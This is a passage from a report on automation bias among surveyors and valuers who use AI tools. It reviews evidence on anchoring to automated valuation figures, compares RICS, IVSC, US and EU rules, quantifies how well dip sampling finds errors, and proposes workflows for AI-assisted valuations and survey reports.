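Evans and colleagues still see some promise in such tools, partly because of earlier experiments they review. In 2000, George, Duffy and Ahuja found that software with a warning did not reduce anchoring on a house's listing price. Lausberg and Dust had better results in Germany in 2017 with the spreadsheet that Evans and colleagues later adapted. The full version reduced the spread of valuations but took longer to use, and the results for a version with only a warning were less convincing.

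In 2014, Tidwell and Gallimore gave some participants access to CoStar, a commercial property database, before they valued vacant industrial land. Those participants used more comparable sales and showed less sign of anchoring on an earlier expert's opinion. This fits the evidence on explanations, which suggests that people check more when checking takes less work. It also fits Chapman and Johnson's finding that anchoring weakened when people considered features that were inconsistent with the anchor. A valuation form could use both approaches by showing nearby sales and asking for the best evidence that the AVM figure is wrong.

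### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they help, strongest first. The columns on transfer are judgements, because researchers have tested almost none of these measures in ordinary valuation or survey work.

| Measure | Evidence | Use in a valuation | Use in a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings on doubtful cases only | Moderate: one randomised trial with physicians | Harder, because AVMs share data | Harder, because a missed defect triggers no warning |
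| Judging first, or another forced pause | Moderate among the public, mixed elsewhere | Easy if the lender withholds the AVM figure | Practical for inspections, but removes the time saved on documents |
| Explanations that are quick to check | Moderate, but a misleading source can do harm | Easy for facts such as floor area | Easy for links to clauses and photographs |
| Training on specific errors | Limited: fewer commission errors in one student experiment | Easy | Easy, but little help with unmarked defects |
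| Software that makes comparables easier to find | Limited and mixed | Fairly easy where good sales data exist | Does not apply |
| A second person | No benefit with a shared screen; little evidence on separate work | Costly | Costly |
| General reminders, warnings and maps of what the AI used | Several tests without a clear benefit | Easy | Easy |

Warnings and forcing designs rank close together at the top. Warnings improved professionals' scores, but the trial tested them on planted errors and measured their effect only once. Forcing designs have been tested more, with less consistent results. For a valuation, making a judgement before seeing the AVM's figure is the better choice because it takes little extra work and leaves a figure that the AVM has not influenced. For a survey, no measure in the table has good evidence that it reduces omission errors, so someone still has to look at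 part of the roof, the lease or the site that the software did not mark.

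## What do professional rules require, and do they match the evidence?

Since 9 March 2026, surveyors who belong to RICS have had to follow a professional standard when they use AI. They must record in writing whether they consider the output reliable enough to use, and a named surveyor must accept responsibility for it. The standard doesn't require them to form their own view before seeing the output, though doing so is probably the most useful check available for a valuation.

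### The RICS standard

The standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), applies worldwide to RICS members and RICS-regulated firms. It covers AI output that has a material impact on a surveying service, which is judged by whether the output can influence the service and in what way. Its examples are summaries that a surveyor relies on when writing a report, text that makes up all or much of an opinion, and recommendations about which part of a building to investigate. The lease summary and the list of roof sections would both count. So would most AVM figures used in a valuation, because the standard defines AI to include systems that infer predictions from data.

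RICS assigns some of the duties to individual members and others to firms.

| Duty | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | Members | Understand how AI systems work and fail, and the risks of errors, biased systems and misuse of data |
| AI register | Firms | List each system with a material impact, its purpose, the date of first use and the next review date |
| Risk register | Firms | Rate each risk and plan for it, and update the register at least every quarter |
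| Reliability decision | Both | Decide in writing whether an output is fit for its purpose |
| Dip samples | Both | Check random outputs at regular intervals when AI produces them automatically or in high volume |
| Disclosure | Both | Tell clients in writing, before using AI, when and why they will use it |

In the reliability decision, the surveyor must list their assumptions and main concerns, give the reason for each concern, and state whether anything could reduce it. They must then conclude whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose. If it cannot, they must tell the client in writing and explain why. The terms of engagement must also set out how a client can challenge the use of AI, seek redress or, where possible, opt out.

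In RICS standards, "must" marks a mandatory duty, and "should" marks recommended practice that a surveyor may replace with something at least as good. The AI standard defines both words, but every duty in it is a "must". It doesn't recommend how many outputs to sample, how often to sample them, or whether to look at the AI's answer first or last. Firms that buy an AI system must record how much practical testing it has had but don't have to test it themselves, so a firm could apparently comply by recording that nobody had tested it.

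### Valuation standards

Valuers must also follow the Red Book, RICS's global valuation standards. RICS's *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025) quotes the Red Book's rule that an AVM output does not comply unless a valuer has applied professional judgement to it. Once an RICS member has done so, the Red Book treats the result as a written valuation. A valuer who looks at an AVM figure and decides to accept it is therefore responsible for it as a valuation.

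The Red Book applies the *International Valuation Standards*, published by the International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC). The current edition (2024) took effect on 31 January 2025. Under these standards, no model can produce a compliant valuation unless the valuer applies professional judgement. The valuer must understand how the model operates and analyse its outputs for accuracy. Unlike the RICS standard on AI, the IVSC standards also require someone to test that the model is accurate enough for its intended use.

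The word "should" is stronger in the IVSC's standards than in RICS's own. The IVSC expects valuers to follow a "should" statement unless they can show that an alternative was sufficient. For example, a valuer's records should include the alternative methods considered and the "risks and biases addressed". A valuer could meet that expectation by recording whether the AVM figure was visible before the valuation.

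The IVSC defines professional judgement as using knowledge, experience and critical reasoning to make an informed decision. The valuer who saw the £460,000 figure, inspected the semi-detached house, weighed the comparables and reported £450,000 could claim to have done this. These standards distinguish a valuer's opinion from an unreviewed AVM figure, but they don't distinguish an opinion anchored to that figure from one formed independently.

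The next edition may add more checks. IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026) would require quality controls on AI whose reasoning the valuer cannot readily explain or verify. Valuers would also have to report any significant use of AI, and every valuation would need "an appropriate level of review and challenge" before the client receives the report. IVSC (2026) plans to issue the final text in January 2027. A reviewer who works from the comparables could detect an anchored valuation, but one who starts with the AVM figure and the valuer's explanation might be anchored too.

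RICS's *Consultation Response* (2026) supports most of the proposals on AI but asks for a definition of "significant use". It opposes detailed rules on how firms organise quality control, partly because they could burden sole practitioners. It also argues that valuers should not have to report AI they use only for "word-processing". That exemption would need care, because Deloitte's staff used AI to format citations and ended up with references to works that did not exist. A chatbot that a surveyor asks only to tidy a paragraph could likewise change "replace" to "renew".

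### American and European rules

The main American rule on lenders' use of AVMs is *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Six federal agencies issued it jointly, and it took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies when mortgage lenders, or firms that turn mortgages into securities, use an AVM to value a borrower's main home. They must have controls designed to make its estimates trustworthy, prevent tampering with the data and limit conflicts of interest. They must also test random samples of the estimates and comply with anti-discrimination law.

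The rule covers AVMs used in decisions about granting or changing a loan, but not those used to monitor existing loans. It also exempts appraisers, according to *Final rule on quality control standards for automated valuation models* from NAR, the American estate agents' association. Some commenters on the draft wanted the rule to bind the companies that build AVMs, because lenders have no control over how the models are built. The agencies replied that lenders could meet their obligations by working with those companies.

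Random testing would help a lender find out how often its AVM is badly wrong, which largely determines whether the AVM does more good than harm. To find out how valuers respond to the AVM's figure, the lender would also have to compare valuations by people who had seen it with valuations by people who had not.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on its output, and can disregard or override that output. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published on 24 July delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028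 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 will probably not cover most AVMs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses as exhaustive, and property valuation is not on it. The closest listed use is judging a person's creditworthiness, which includes credit scoring for mortgages (William Fry, *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*), but an AVM that only values a house does not judge a person.

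However, the draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. Suppose a lender's software combines an AVM figure with an applicant's income and spending, then recommends approval or refusal. The whole system, including the AVM, could be high-risk. The lender's supplier could not avoid that classification just by adding a human reviewer, because the system's purpose would stay the same.

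Awareness of automation bias may do little by itself to reduce it. Training on the specific errors helped students somewhat in Skitka's flight task, while general warnings and reminders have shown no clear benefit. If suppliers respond to Article 14 by adding a line of small print under each output, the small print will probably have little effect.

### How the RICS duties compare with the evidence

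The test of material impact depends partly on surveyors recognising what has influenced them, which people often fail to do. Most of the estate agents in the 1987 experiment said the listing price had not affected them. A valuer who reads £460,000 on an instruction sheet and then works from comparables might sincerely conclude that the AVM had no material impact. The standard requires a record only when the surveyor decides that the impact is material, so a surveyor who wrongly decides that it is not may leave no record.

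It is also unclear whether a valuer counts as using an AI system when the lender has printed the system's estimate on the instruction. The estimate can anchor the valuer either way, so a cautious firm would apply the standard to any AI estimate the valuer has seen.

The knowledge requirement covers errors and bias in the AI, but not the surveyor's own tendency to over-rely on it. The standard's introduction does warn against complacency, and at least once a year firms must train staff who use AI. A firm could use that training to teach staff about commission and omission errors with examples from its own work, but it could also comply by giving a general lecture on how language models work. The physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of AI training, and the planted errors still misled them.

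The main weakness of the reliability decision is that a valuer can write it after choosing a value. Suppose a valuer who has settled on £450,000 then writes that the AVM assumes average condition, that nearby sales are slightly below its £460,000 figure, and that the figure is reasonable as supporting evidence. The valuer may sincerely believe each statement, but the £460,000 may already have influenced which sales they chose and how much weight they gave them. The pilots who remembered cues that had not been there show that an honest explanation can be wrong.

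RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* argues that surveyors must use their judgement to frame the work at the start, as well as take responsibility for it at the end. One way to frame the work is to value the house before consulting the AI, but the standard does not require this.

The decision could still reduce anchoring if surveyors take the list of concerns seriously. In Chapman and Johnson's experiments, anchoring weakened when people considered features that did not fit the number. A surveyor could do this by writing "The AVM assumes 120 square metres, but I measured 96". The standard would apparently also accept "AVMs may not reflect the condition of a property", which is true of almost every house and so gives the valuer no reason to change this valuation.

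Listing concerns helps less with omission errors, such as the condition missing from the lease summary, because the surveyor is judging the output and the omitted information does not appear in it.

The requirement for a named surveyor makes responsibility clear, but may not make surveyors check more. Accountability had no significant effect when researchers imposed it on pilots, and valuers already sign their valuations. Disclosure lets a client object to the use of AI or ask how the surveyor checked its output, but no one seems to have tested whether disclosure makes surveyors more careful.

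### How much a dip sample can find

Dip samples fit the evidence better, because they can reveal errors that nobody suspected. How well they work depends on the number of outputs in the sample and on how many errors the checker notices:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate × share of errors noticed)^number of checks

Suppose 2% of a firm's AI outputs are wrong and a surveyor checks 50 at random. If the surveyor notices every error, the chance of finding at least one is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). If the surveyor notices only half of them, the chance falls to about 39% (1 − 0.99^50).

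| Outputs checked | Checker notices every error | Checker notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% |

It is realistic to assume that a checker notices half of the errors. The trainees who checked software reports on welds accepted more than half of the planted errors, even though they knew that checking was their task.

A sample check that finds no errors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 6% of outputs were wrong, a perfect checker who sampled 50 would find no errors about one time in 20. If the checker noticed only half the errors, the chance would be the same with 12% of outputs wrong. A firm that recorded "50 checked, no errors" in its risk register could not safely rate the risk of wrong outputs as low.

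The standard requires surveyors to "scrutinise" the sampled outputs but doesn't define the word. A surveyor could reread each lease summary, compare it with the clauses it cites, or read the whole lease and write a new summary before looking at the AI's. Only someone who reads the whole lease is likely to find a missing condition. This takes longer, but the table shows that 50 checks that catch every error are as good as 100 that catch half. So a thorough check is the better use of time if it takes less than twice as long as a quick one.

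A random sample may also contain few of the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 5% of the houses a firm values with an AVM are unusual, and the AVM is badly wrong on 20% of those but only 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is about 2%, and a random sample of 50 would typically contain two or three unusual houses. If the firm also checked ten unusual houses, it would have an 89% chance of finding at least one error among them. It would still need the random sample to find errors it didn't expect.

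A dip sample mainly tests whether a process is working, and gives an individual client little protection. If 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain one of them on average, which leaves 19 in clients' reports. To find those, the firm has to work out what caused the error and search for other cases with the same cause.

*RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors*, written by the law firm CMS for insurers and their clients, suggests that expectations for dip sampling may emerge as surveyors gain experience. Until then, one firm could check five outputs a year and another 50 a month, and both could claim to be sampling at regular intervals.

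### The case for the standard

Some of these gaps follow from the type of document RICS wrote. Ward (2026), in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*, describes it as a conduct standard, which sets requirements without technical detail. It has to cover house valuations, drone photographs, lease summaries and cost estimates. A rule that surveyors must form their own judgement before seeing the AI's output would suit a valuation, but it would cancel the time saved on a lease summary. RICS could put such a rule in the Red Book instead, where it would apply only to valuers.

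General duties also last longer than technical ones. A rule about how to check a particular language model could be out of date within months, but a duty to decide whether an output is reliable will still apply to whatever replaces that model. Ward adds that RICS will review the standard regularly, so RICS could introduce more specific duties as evidence from surveyors accumulates.

The records help a firm trace which valuations a later-discovered error affected, a benefit that experiments on individual decisions do not measure. Suppose a firm learns in 2027 that its AVM has been using floor areas that include demolished extensions. The AI register shows when the firm began using the AVM and for what purpose. The reliability decisions show which valuations relied on it and who accepted responsibility. The firm can then recheck those valuations and warn the clients. Without the records, it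 might have to search every file or wait for complaints.

Surveyors also have reason to take the duties seriously, because RICS considers its standards in disciplinary cases and a court probably would too. A written decision gives a client's lawyer something specific to question. For example, the lawyer could point out that the surveyor recorded the floor area as correct when the site notes show a different measurement.

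Firms could learn much more from the records if they added the valuer's first figure, the AVM's figure and the final figure to each valuation. These are enough to calculate the weight of advice. If valuers give the AVM a weight of 0.4 both on houses where it later proves accurate and on houses where it proves badly wrong, they cannot tell its good figures from its bad ones. Recording the numbers would take a few seconds, but the standard does not require it.

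A fair objection is that the paperwork takes time. If each reliability decision takes ten minutes, a valuer who completes four valuations a day spends 40 minutes on these documents, and might find more errors by spending that time on extra comparables. The paperwork need not displace useful checks if the valuer uses it to record checks that are worth doing anyway.

### Workflow for an AVM-assisted valuation

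In the two workflows below, "required" means the step is mandatory under a current RICS or international valuation standard. "Tested" means researchers have tried something similar, though usually on other people or tasks. "Inferred" means the step follows from other evidence but does not seem to have been tested directly. The first workflow uses the semi-detached house, for which the lender has an AVM figure of £460,000.

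| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. The firm enters the AVM in its register and tells the lender in writing when and why the valuer will use it. | Required |
| 2. An administrator removes the AVM figure from the instruction before the valuer opens it. | Inferred |
| 3. The valuer inspects and measures the house, chooses comparables and records a first figure of £400,000. | Judging first: tested, with mixed results |
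| 4. The valuer opens the AVM output and compares its facts with the inspection. The AVM assumes 120 square metres, but the valuer measured 96. | Analysing the output: required. Quick factual checks: tested |
| 5. The valuer writes down the best evidence against the AVM figure and against the first figure, then settles on a value. | Tested on anchoring, but not with AVMs |
| 6. A named surveyor completes the reliability decision and accepts responsibility for how the valuer used the output. | Required |
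| 7. The valuer saves the first figure, the AVM figure and the final figure, with a reason for any change. | Reasons: required. Saving all three figures: inferred |
| 8. The lender decides whether to order a review by comparing the AVM figure with the valuer's first figure. | Inferred |
| 9. If the firm uses the AVM in high volume, it adds the case to the pool for random dip samples. | Required |

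Step 8 uses the first figure because the final one may have moved towards the AVM and hidden the gap. The lender should still rely on the final valuation, which may be better because it takes the AVM into account.

A valuer who has already seen the £460,000 figure can no longer produce an independent one in steps 2 and 3. The valuer can note this on the file and concentrate on step 5. For an expensive or unusual property, the firm could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the AVM figure to choose the comparables.

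### Workflow for an AI-assisted survey report

Suppose a surveyor uses software to rank 40 sections of a school roof from drone photographs, then asks a language model to turn the site notes into a report.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. The firm enters both systems in its register and tells the school in writing what each will do. | Required |
| 2. The surveyor walks round the roof and notes visible defects before opening the software's list. | Judging first: tested on other tasks, with mixed results |
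| 3. The surveyor inspects the ten listed sections, plus five chosen at random from the other 30. | Random sections: inferred |
| 4. The surveyor records any defects that the software did not list, and inspects more sections if there are several. | Inferred |
| 5. The language model drafts the report, and the surveyor checks each statement against the notes and photographs. | Deciding whether the draft is reliable: required. This method: inferred |
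| 6. The surveyor goes through the notes in order and ticks off each defect in the draft. | Inferred |
| 7. A named surveyor completes a reliability decision covering both the list and the draft. | Required |
| 8. If the firm produces such reports in high volume, another surveyor redoes a random sample from the original photographs and notes. | Dip sample: required. Redoing the work: inferred |

Steps 5 and 6 compare the draft with the notes in opposite directions. One goes through the draft to find statements that the notes don't support, such as a crack that the notes record as a stain. The other goes through the notes to find anything the draft has left out, such as a high damp reading. Neither check can find a defect that the surveyor never noted, so steps 2 and 3 have to take place while the surveyor is still on the roof.
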